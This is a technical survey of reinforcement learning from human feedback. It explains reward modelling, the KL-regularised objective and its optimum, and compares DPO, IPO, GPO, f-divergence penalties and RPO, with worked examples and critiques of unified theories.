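# Unified theories of reinforcement learning from human feedback: what they claim, what they assume and what the evidence shows

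## How RLHF works and what a theory of it should explain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People pick the better of two responses, many times over, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give responses numerical scores that predict those choices. Developers then train the first model to write responses that score well, while keeping it close to its starting point. They mainly use RLHF on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models first learn to predict internet text and need further training before they follow instructions reliably.

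Several researchers have argued that the two halves of RLHF are one problem, even though fitting a score to comparisons is statistics and adjusting a language model by trial and error is closer to control engineering. They argue that this view explains which training methods succeed, which fail and how a model's writing changes. Assessing their argument requires a more detailed account of the procedure, a few definitions and one formula.

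### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. This distribution, written π(y|x), is the model's policy, and each training step below changes it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and its method became the template for RLHF. The team started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate such examples on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model also serves as the reference model, π_ref, which stays fixed so that later steps can measure how far the policy has moved from it.

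Then came the comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs), and the team trained a reward model r(x,y) on the pairs. Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

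*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two responses' rewards gives the chance that a person picks one over the other, just as the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-reward response, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

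For a pair in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the reward model's training loss is −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ). If both responses have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Over many labels, the best-fitting gap between two scores is the one that predicts the observed preference rate. Because the loss depends only on gaps, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues could shift the scores to make the contractors' demonstrations average zero.

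The reward model is fitted to noisy choices made by a small group of people. Contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had been trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not with "human values" in any broader sense.

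In the last step the policy writes responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in this case) adjusts the policy to raise

J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference model, with a weight β that the developer chooses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that this set-up keeps little of ordinary reinforcement learning. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas here the episode ends after one prompt, one response and one score. This makes the theory simpler, because theorists can treat an entire response as a single choice.

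*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives another. Its labellers judged only the style of a passage, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic. From the start, the KL term was partly a safeguard against a bad reward model and partly a way to specify what the designers wanted. Theories of RLHF differ over which of these it really is.

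### Origins, and the place of preference training in 2026

Before RLHF was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues used it on Atari games and simulated robots, where people compared video clips one or two seconds long. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for most of the tasks, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time. The researchers also found that collecting feedback during training, rather than all at the start, stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

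Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 774 million parameters. Five thousand comparisons were enough to make its prose more cheerful or more descriptive. When trained to summarise, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, even with 60,000 labels, yet labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time. The team took this as a sign that labellers had been rewarding something easy to check instead of the quality the researchers had in mind. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising labellers more closely and using larger models. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate examples. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries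 to instructions in general, and labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

By late 2026, preference training is one of several parts of post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists the others as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, in figures Lambert reproduces, that post-training accounts for 55% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024. The estimates do not separate preference training from training on checkable tasks, but Lambert describes large runs with around a million task environments, which suggests that most of the growth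 is in the latter.

Developers often combine training on preferences with training on checkable problems. The open Tülu 3 recipe uses supervised fine-tuning, then about a million preference pairs, then a small run on checkable problems. DeepSeek R1's final stage mixes checkable rewards with preference-based reward models. Several 2026 systems train separate specialists and then merge them into one model.

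### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over responses,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ).

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Swapping p and q can change its value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. RLHF uses KL(π‖π_ref), which averages over responses that the trained policy writes. Most authors call this the reverse KL. It becomes large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write, but it increases only a little when the policy stops writing things that the reference model writes. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's responses, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability of writing any one of them approaches zero.

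In practice, training code computes the penalty on sampled text instead of summing over all responses. It can do this token by token, because the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens (words or fragments of words).

### The reward-tilted distribution

Suppose the reward and β are fixed and the policy may be any distribution at all. Which one maximises the objective? The answer takes three lines. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, define

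π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log( π_opt(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt. The optimum is therefore π_opt, the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is called the reward-tilted distribution. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the formula down in 2019, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) builds an interpretation on it, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes essentially this proof "for completeness".

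Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: A is vague, B is accurate, and C is accurate and clear. The reference model generates them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Reward gaps of this size are realistic. The 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 if every pair had the same gap and labellers chose independently.

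With β = 1, the tilted weights are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. They sum to Z = 2.793, and dividing each weight by Z gives the second row below.

| Policy | A (r = 0) | B (r = 1) | C (r = 2) | Expected reward | KL(π‖π_ref), nats | KL(π_ref‖π), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
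| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00007 | 0.99993 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 11.4 |

At β = 1, the policy nearly doubles its expected reward with a KL divergence of about a third of a nat. At β = 0.1, it almost always produces C. The last two columns start nearly equal but end far apart because concentrating on C raises the reverse KL to at most log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, while the forward KL keeps growing as the probability of A approaches zero.

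B's probability falls even though its reward of 1 is above the reference average of 0.7. It falls slightly at β = 1 and by almost half at β = 0.5. Under the formula, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, and a better response can raise that threshold above the reward of a decent one. The threshold is 1.03 at β = 1 and 1.31 at β = 0.5.

The identity for J(π) also implies that any policy scores below the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π_opt. At β = 1, the optimum scores 1.03 and the reference model, without further training, scores 0.70. A policy that always writes C gets the highest reward, but a KL penalty of 1.61 nats reduces its score to 0.39, which is lower than the reference model's.

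*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. Rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would therefore give the same probabilities and KL values as in the table, with every expected reward 5 points higher. The optimal policy also depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 in one paper is therefore comparable to a β of 0.1 in another only if their rewards are on the same scale.

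The optimum has a simple formula, but it is hard to reach for real text because Z sums over every possible response, far too many to list. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum in one controlled case, a small model rewarded by an automatic sentiment classifier, by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After two million training episodes, the policy's reward was still well below the best available at its level of KL, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences the estimate became impractical. Theorists often set this difficulty aside. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, assume an "oracle" that returns the tilted distribution exactly and defer the question of how to compute it.

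### What the data must contain

The formula takes the reward as given, but RLHF has to learn it from comparisons, so the outcome depends on which responses people compared. Online training uses responses sampled from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed set. The distinction applies separately to the reward model's data and to the policy's updates, and papers do not always specify which. InstructGPT mixed the two. Most of its comparisons involved responses from the earlier, supervised models, but its reinforcement learning step sampled new responses from the policy as it changed. When Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons online for summarisation, labellers preferred the resulting model to its offline counterpart about two-thirds of the time. Collecting comparisons online made no difference for the simpler style tasks.

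The issue is coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses that the policy of interest would write. A common measure is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the distribution that produced the data. If the reference model supplies the data in the three-response example, this ratio is at most 2.6 for the optimal policy at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1, and a modest sample will contain C many times. Good coverage is much harder to get in language. Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment model drift 10 nats from its reference. At that distance, the policy's responses are about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, on a geometric average. Data from the reference model will contain few such responses, so their rewards have to be extrapolated.

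Theorems differ in how much coverage they require. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, distinguish global coverage, where the ratio stays bounded for every policy, from partial coverage, where it must stay bounded only for the optimal policy. Xiong and colleagues consider global coverage extremely hard to satisfy, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a weaker condition, which compares the learned reward's errors under the target policy with its errors under the data and can hold even when the raw ratio is infinite.

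The other standard assumption is realisability, which means that the class of models being trained contains the true reward or the optimal policy. If a reward model's score is a constant multiple of the response's length, for example, and B is the longest of the three responses, the model always ranks B first or last. No value of the constant would make it rank C above B and B above A, and more data would not help. Large neural networks are much more flexible, but whether they are flexible enough is an empirical question that proofs assuming realisability do not answer.

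### What a unified theory claims

The pipeline is a procedure and the tilted-distribution result is a short theorem about one objective, so they do not yet amount to a theory of RLHF. Someone who offers a unified account is claiming much more, and that larger claim can be divided into five.

1. The objective is the right one. There should be a reason to subtract a KL penalty, a reason for its direction, and some principle for choosing β.
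2. Different methods agree under conditions one can state. DPO, for example, trains a policy directly on comparisons with no separate reward model, and its appeal rests on reaching the same optimum as the two-stage procedure.
3. Where methods disagree, the theory accounts for which does better, for instance why fresh samples so often beat a fixed dataset.
4. The theory identifies when optimisation goes wrong. If the reward model overrates C, a smaller β does more harm, and a useful theory would say at what point a higher learned reward stops going with responses that people like better.
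5. It describes what happens to the outputs: which responses become likelier, how much variety survives, and whether responses that people preferred can lose probability during training meant to favour them.

The first claim is less secure than the popularity of the objective suggests. *Beyond RLHF* argues that existing proofs typically show an algorithm converging to the optimum of the RLHF objective under the true reward, and so assume that the objective was worth optimising. It also argues that β doesn't behave as a statistical penalty should. In ordinary statistics the pull towards a starting point should fade as data accumulate, but letting β shrink to zero drives the policy towards a single response, as the bottom row of the table shows, and keeping it positive limits learning even with unlimited data. This objection depends on treating the penalty as a statistical device. A developer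 who simply wants a model that stays close to the reference has no reason to let β shrink.

Theories also support these claims in different ways, which are easily confused. Some re-describe a method. For example, the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt) restates maximising reward as matching a distribution. This may suggest new algorithms, but the identity is true whatever the reward is, so no experiment on a trained model could count against it.

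Others derive a method from assumptions that do not already contain it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* derives the objective from the problem of updating a prior on evidence, and *Beyond RLHF* derives something close to it from an assumption about how people's choices reveal an ideal language model. Such a derivation gives a reason for the objective, but the reason is only as good as the premises. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) sensibly suggests recording what mathematical object each theory controls, under what assumptions, and what it leaves out.

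Prediction is the most demanding thing to ask of a theory. Raheja and Pochhi say their classification of methods is "predictive", not just organisational, because particular design choices lead to particular failures. Such claims need to be checked individually. For example, they attribute mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's output to a few responses, to KL penalties that are too strong. At the exact optimum, however, collapse comes from a penalty that is too weak, since a strong one preserves the reference model's variety. A theorem later in their paper also attributes collapse to the absence of a penalty.

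*Beyond RLHF* claims to give the first theoretical explanation of why methods that train on their own samples typically outperform methods such as DPO. Researchers had observed this before the theory was developed, so the theory explains a known result. The explanation also relies on comparing upper bounds on two methods' errors, and the method with the smaller upper bound does not necessarily have the smaller error.

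A full prediction would specify, before training, how often each kind of response will appear, given a reference model, a reward and a value of β. For A, B and C, the formula gives these frequencies to three decimal places. For a language model, the same prediction requires estimating the tilted distribution over a set of responses too large to list, and it holds only if training reaches that distribution.

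## The view that every method maximises reward minus a KL penalty

Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't require computing Z, the normalising constant of the reward-tilted distribution, because Z is the same for both. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this fact, and it is the best argument for the simplest unified theory of RLHF. This theory treats reward modelling and policy training as two ways of writing one problem, maximising reward minus a KL penalty, and other preference methods as variations on it. The mathematics is sound for DPO, but the common objective is defined more loosely as theorists extend it to more methods.

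### Training on comparisons without a reward model

The derivation of the reward-tilted distribution rested on the identity

r(y) = β log( π_opt(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both rewards contain β log Z, so it cancels, leaving

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log( π_opt(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π_opt(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ).

This formula predicts people's choices without a reward model and without Z. Nobody knows π_opt in advance, so Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in its place and adjust it until the formula fits the recorded choices. Each comparison contributes the loss

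−log σ( β log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ).

The direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss is the reward model's loss from two-stage RLHF, with the score replaced by β log(π/π_ref), which is called the implicit reward. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses already in the dataset, so the policy never has to generate text during training.

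The three-response example, with rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, illustrates this. At β = 1 the optimal policy's implicit rewards are log(0.179/0.5) = −1.03, log(0.292/0.3) = −0.03 and log(0.529/0.2) = 0.97. Each is 1.03 (log Z) below the true reward, so the gap between C and A is still 2. At β = 0.5 the implicit rewards are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69, and the gap is again 2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, so DPO can represent any pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

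A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the rejected response y_l, with weight β σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The weight is largest when the policy gives the rejected response the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

The weighting also explains how disagreement among labellers keeps the policy near the reference model, even though the loss contains no KL term. In the example, people prefer C to A 88% of the time. Once the implicit gap reaches 2, each label in favour of C widens it with weight 0.12β, and each label in favour of A narrows it with weight 0.88β. Labels for C are more common by the same ratio, so the two effects cancel and the gap stays at 2.

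The algebra produced an algorithm, DPO, that takes less compute than PPO-based RLHF. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO-based RLHF and matched or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. However, the proof concerns exact optima. DPO and two-stage RLHF can produce different models when the data or the models are limited.

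### An objective written in terms of preferences

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, rewrote the problem without rewards. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a person prefers y to y′. Their objective, Ψ-preference optimisation or ΨPO, is to maximise

E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that produced the comparison data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of a number between 0 and 1. This is the KL-regularised objective with the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over y′ as the reward, so its optimum is again a reward-tilted distribution.

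One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q/(1 − q) ). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant that does not affect the optimum. The log-odds version of ΨPO therefore has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO.

This agreement depends on the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 90% of the time and y₂ to y₃ 90% of the time, but y₁ to y₃ only 60% of the time, no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits all three figures. When the data contain every pair equally often, averaging log-odds puts y₁ 1.74 points above y₃, whereas the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put it 1.51 above. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO still matches RLHF here, because both use the best-fitting rewards, but the log-odds version of ΨPO no longer matches them. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026),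 DPO's optimum generally has no explicit formula.

The other important choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). The reward of a response is its win rate against the responses in the data. In the three-response example, if the data come from the reference model, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces C 26% of the time, compared with 20% for the reference model and 53% for the log-odds version. Win rates can differ by at most 1, so the same β keeps the policy much closer to the reference model.

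### When everyone prefers the same response

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At a probability of 1, the log-odds and the factor e^(r/β) are infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability however large β is. DPO's training steps then keep widening the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, because no label favours the losing response.

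This can happen even when people disagree, because the labels collected may all agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer y to y′, three independent labels will all favour y 51% of the time. If each pair has only one label, the recorded preference is always unanimous.

IPO sets a finite target instead. Write ρ for the log-ratio margin, log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ). For each comparison the IPO loss is, up to a constant factor,

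( ρ − 1/(2β) )².

Opposite labels on the same pair pull ρ in opposite directions, so disagreement shrinks the margin. Unanimous labels widen it only as far as 1/(2β). Suppose there are two responses, the reference model produces them equally often, and everyone prefers the first. Under DPO, the optimal model always produces the first response, whatever β is. Under IPO, it does so with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

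Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in an experiment with three responses and one label for each pair. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on the top response at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was large. But their policy was a table of three numbers, which can fit any set of labels exactly. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and developers usually stop training well before it fits every label. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps, and suggest that two-stage RLHF is more robust because reward models in practice underfit and so never reach infinite scores.

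The flaw seems to matter less at realistic scale. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) tuned the settings of DPO and IPO separately while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, even though it relies on a stronger assumption about preferences.

### Changing the loss

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe that predicting which of two responses a person prefers is a classification problem, for which statisticians have devised many loss functions. Their framework, GPO, trains the policy to minimise the average of f(βρ), where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. Some choices of f reproduce published methods, including SLiC, an early method that trains directly on comparisons.

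| Method | f(z), with z = βρ | Effect once the margin is large |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | keeps widening the margin, ever more slowly |
| SLiC (without its imitation term) | max(0, 1 − z) | stops at z = 1 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | pulls the margin back to z = 1 |
| No earlier counterpart | e^(−z) | keeps widening the margin, ever more slowly |

For any such f, Tang and colleagues prove that the best policy is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward model that minimises the same f. They do this by applying the substitution used to derive DPO to the whole family. The objectives all have the same form, but the reward depends on f. The logistic loss recovers the Bradley–Terry reward where one exists, and the squared loss recovers the win rate.

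The methods don't share a scale for β either. In the table, IPO's target margin is 1/β, twice the target in Azar and colleagues' version. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that, at the start of training, the size of DPO's update is proportional to β and the size of IPO's is proportional to 1/β, so lowering β makes DPO's updates smaller and IPO's larger.

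What replaces the KL penalty in these losses? For a small margin,

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½ f″(0)β²ρ².

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term favours a wider margin. The third penalises any departure from the reference model, as the KL penalty does, but it averages over responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that a gradient step on the true KL divergence is equivalent to one on a similar squared penalty averaged over the policy's own responses. Because the third term covers only the dataset, a policy can match the reference model on those responses and drift away from it on others. If the comparisons in the example involved only A and B, the loss would fix the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of C.

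When Tang and colleagues trained summarisers, the squared penalty and the KL divergence rose together if β was large, but this relationship did not hold if β was small. Even with a large β, the KL divergence grew from about 0.3 to 32 while the squared penalty, which training controls, grew from 0.03 to 3.2, so a small increase in the penalty goes with a much larger increase in KL.

They also compared six losses, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model, and the peaks were similar in height and KL divergence. The peak came near β = 1 for the squared loss and its truncated variant, and near β = 10 for most of the others.

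The expansion predicts the direction of this difference for DPO. The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| measures how strongly a loss regularises near the start, and it is 1 for IPO and ½ for DPO, so DPO needs a larger β. But the prediction fails for the exponential loss, which also has a ratio of 1 but peaked at a similar β to DPO. The results fit better with Tang and colleagues' other explanation, in the last column of the table, that losses which never stop widening the margin need a larger β to keep the policy near the reference. For this family, the unified view explains why methods with different formulas perform alike once tuned, and roughly how to tune them.

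### Changing the penalty

The KL divergence belongs to a large family called f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence from the policy π to the reference model π_ref is the average of f( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) over responses y sampled from the reference model. Taking f(u) = u log u gives the usual reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

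Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, asked which of these penalties allow DPO's trick. At the optimum, they show,

r(y) = β f′( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + constant,

provided that f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. The constant then cancels between two responses as before. With reverse KL, forward KL and several others, the slope f′ falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimum never removes a response entirely. The plain chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², fails the test. Its slope at zero is only −2, so the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula then acquires an extra term that differs between responses and does not cancel.

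Wang and colleagues wanted alternatives to reverse KL because they link it to a loss of variety. With forward KL, the optimum is π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, the two penalties give similar results at β = 1, with C at 57% under forward KL and 53% under reverse KL. At β = 0.1, the vague response A has a probability of 2.5% under forward KL, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁹ under reverse KL. Forward KL makes the output more varied, but partly because it keeps bad answers. Wang and colleagues also found a trade-off between reward and diversity when they compared divergences in their experiments.

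Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the most general analysis so far in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*. They study online training, where the learner chooses which responses to show people. One of their algorithms adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses with little data. The other concentrates on responses whose optimal probability would change most if the reward estimate were slightly wrong. For the first algorithm, they prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, for every divergence that meets Wang and colleagues' condition. The proof assumes that the true reward follows Bradley–Terry and is among a finite set of candidates.

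The divergence affects the constant in front of log T. The constant is 1 for reverse KL, at least 1 for forward KL, and below 1 for a mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared, which other researchers have proposed as a defence against errors in the reward. In simulations with ten possible actions and a linear reward, the mixture led to smaller shortfalls than reverse KL. The simulations did not include forward KL. However, Wu and colleagues measure each shortfall on an objective that includes the penalty for that divergence. A smaller constant means that a learner gets close to the optimum for that penalty sooner, but does not imply that people would prefer the resulting policy.

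These results weaken the claim that KL is what preference methods have in common. Most of the mathematics holds for any penalty that keeps the probability of every response above zero, so the choice of KL needs another justification.

### Matching the size of the reward gap

DPO records only which response won. A narrow preference for C over B counts as much as an overwhelming one for C over A, unless repeated labels reveal the difference. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe a framework, RPO, developed at the chip company NVIDIA, that uses the size of the gap as well. It requires a separate reward model r* and trains the policy to minimise

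D[ r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) ‖ η( r*(y₁) − r*(y₂) ) ].

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, η rescales the reward model's scores, and D measures how far apart the two gaps are. One version of D is the squared difference. Another converts each gap into a preference probability with σ and takes the KL divergence between the two probabilities.

The formula reduces to DPO with the KL version and an infinite target gap, and to IPO with the squared version and a fixed target. The infinite gap means that DPO treats the winner of each comparison as infinitely better than the loser, and only contrary labels correct this. This is another way of stating Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO.

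The framework also covers a form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy samples several responses to a prompt and D is a squared difference, measured relative to the average of the other responses. Fitting reward gaps then gives the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a simpler alternative to PPO that reinforces above-average responses.

PPO lies outside the framework because it assigns credit to individual tokens. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length, fits only partly. SimPO normally trains the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a set margin, but it fits the framework only if that margin is zero. The fit also requires a "reference model" whose probabilities do not form a valid distribution.

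The paper's experiments are more informative than its list of special cases. Sun and colleagues treated the preferences of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, and trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 120,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. KTO, in the third row, learns from responses individually labelled good or bad.

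| Method | Responses | Reward used | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fixed pairs | judge's choices | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| SimPO | fixed pairs | judge's choices | 71.6 | 79.6 |
| KTO | fixed | judge's choices | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| RPO, KL version | fixed pairs | judge's scores | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO, squared version | fixed pairs | judge's scores | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO, KL version | fresh samples | judge's scores | 78.6 | 85.7 |
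| RPO, squared version (RLOO) | fresh samples | judge's scores | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| RPO, KL version | fresh samples | learned reward | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| RPO, squared version (RLOO) | fresh samples | learned reward | 57.3 | 52.6 |

Fresh samples helped when the judge's own scores were available. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made little difference to offline training. Repeating online training three times, using each new model as the reference for the next round, raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate to 93.8% on a separate set of prompts.

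The two versions of RPO directly test the unified view. Both distances are zero at the same policy, the reward-tilted distribution for the judge's scores, so in theory the two versions should produce the same model given the same β and η. With fresh samples, the resulting models differed by less than a point at 8 billion parameters but by seven points at 70 billion, and the squared version's training became unstable partway through. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs and Sun and colleagues tuned each method separately, but a shared optimum evidently does not guarantee similar models.

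The reward model has the largest effect in the table. When Sun and colleagues trained one on the preference data, as a developer with only human labels would have to, online training barely improved on the starting model. The learned reward kept rising while the judge's score fell. DPO, which used only the preference data, did far better.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) is more favourable to explicit models. In controlled experiments, Zhang found that the separate preference model is a key reason why repeated rounds of DPO outperform a single offline round. The two findings are compatible if an explicit model's usefulness depends on its quality. But RPO takes r* as given, so developers cannot use it to judge when a learned reward is good enough.

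### Sorting the methods

Raheja and Pochhi present the broadest version of this view in a survey published in January 2026. They sort preference methods along three axes: the model of how people choose, how training limits departure from the reference model, and where the responses come from. For instance, DPO and PPO-based RLHF both use the Bradley–Terry model, but DPO uses an implicit KL penalty and offline data, while PPO-based RLHF uses an explicit KL penalty and online data.

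These axes are a convenient way to index the many methods. Raheja and Pochhi call them "orthogonal", but Tang and colleagues' results contradict this. Replacing the logistic loss with the squared loss changes both the reward the policy fits and the strength of the regularisation. In offline training, the regularisation also depends on which responses are in the data.

Raheja and Pochhi attribute their survey's central definition, ΨPO, to Azar and colleagues, but the objective they give is GPO, the average of a convex function Ψ of the log-ratio margin. In the original ΨPO, the policy maximises a non-decreasing function Ψ of a preference probability, minus an explicit KL penalty. IPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = q in the original and to Ψ(z) = (z − 1)² in the survey. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another preference method, keeps the original form.

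Azar and colleagues' objective covers two-stage RLHF because it includes the policy's own responses. Replacing it with a loss on a fixed set of labelled pairs removes those responses, so the framework no longer covers two-stage RLHF.

Raheja and Pochhi's theorem derives three methods from their definition: DPO, IPO and SLiC. Elsewhere they claim that KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are special cases too, without deriving them, and the formulas do not fit:

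- KTO's loss applies to single responses, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* sets out, so it contains no margin between two.
- SimPO has no reference model and normalises by length. Even the more flexible RPO framework accommodates it only on the conditions that Sun and colleagues describe.
- ORPO adds an imitation loss to a comparison of odds. Zhao and colleagues relate its comparison term to a length-normalised DPO without a reference model, but through an upper bound that assumes the policy already ranks each pair correctly.
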